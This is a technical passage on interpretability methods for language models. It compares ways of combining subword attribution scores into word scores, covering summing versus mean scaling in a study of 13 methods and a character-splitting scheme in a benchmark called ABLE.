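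For signed scores from gradient times input, summing over a word's pieces has the same justification as summing over dimensions. If we multiply the embeddings of all three pieces by one number *s*, then *s* = 0 removes the whole word and *s* = 1 leaves it unchanged. The derivative of the output with respect to *s*, at *s* = 1, is the sum of the three dot products. This argument doesn't apply to norms. Three pieces with norms of 1 add up to 3 even if their effects cancel, so summing norms favours split words more strongly than summing signed scores.

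Saifullah and colleagues add up all the dimension scores of a word and then scale down larger groups. In their setup, a word with *n* tokens gets

$$a_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d} a_{kj},$$

where $a_{kj}$ is the score for dimension *j* of token *k*. This is the mean of the token sums, or −0.2 for "unconvincing". They chose the scaling so that words with more features would not appear more important merely because of their size, and so that they could rank words alongside image patches. The cost is that the word scores no longer add up to the change in output, and the study accordingly measures completeness on the unscaled scores.

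The scaling can also affect methods unequally. If an occlusion method removes a whole word and copies the resulting score to each of the word's *n*·*d* numbers, the sum of those scores grows with *n*, and dividing by *n* removes that growth. Integrated gradients divides a word's effect among the same numbers, so the sum doesn't automatically grow, and dividing by *n* makes split words look less important. Occlusion ranked best overall among the 13 methods in the study, while gradient times input was among the lowest on most measures. The published rankings use one scaling rule, so they don't show how much the scaling affected the results.

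*ABLE* combines pieces because it compares 239 language models, whose tokenizers may split the same text differently, and needs scores for the same units in each. It divides each token's score evenly among the token's characters, then adds up the character scores in each word. In the example, the two characters of "un" get −0.45 each, the seven of "convinc" get about +0.07 each, and the three of "ing" get about −0.07 each. The twelve scores again add up to −0.6.

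When a token lies entirely inside one word, sharing its score among characters therefore changes nothing, and the word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. This sum also stays the same however a tokenizer divides the word. With a mean, a model that splits "unconvincing" into three tokens would give it a third of the score it gets from a model that keeps it whole, even if the word had the same effect in both.

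The characters matter when a token crosses a word boundary. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, and *ABLE* assigns the score of a space to the preceding word. If the space counts as one of the token's characters, a token made of a space and "dull" gives a fifth of its score to the preceding word, and a token made of a space and "a" gives half. Short words would then lose a larger share of their scores than long ones, although the total for the text would still be correct.
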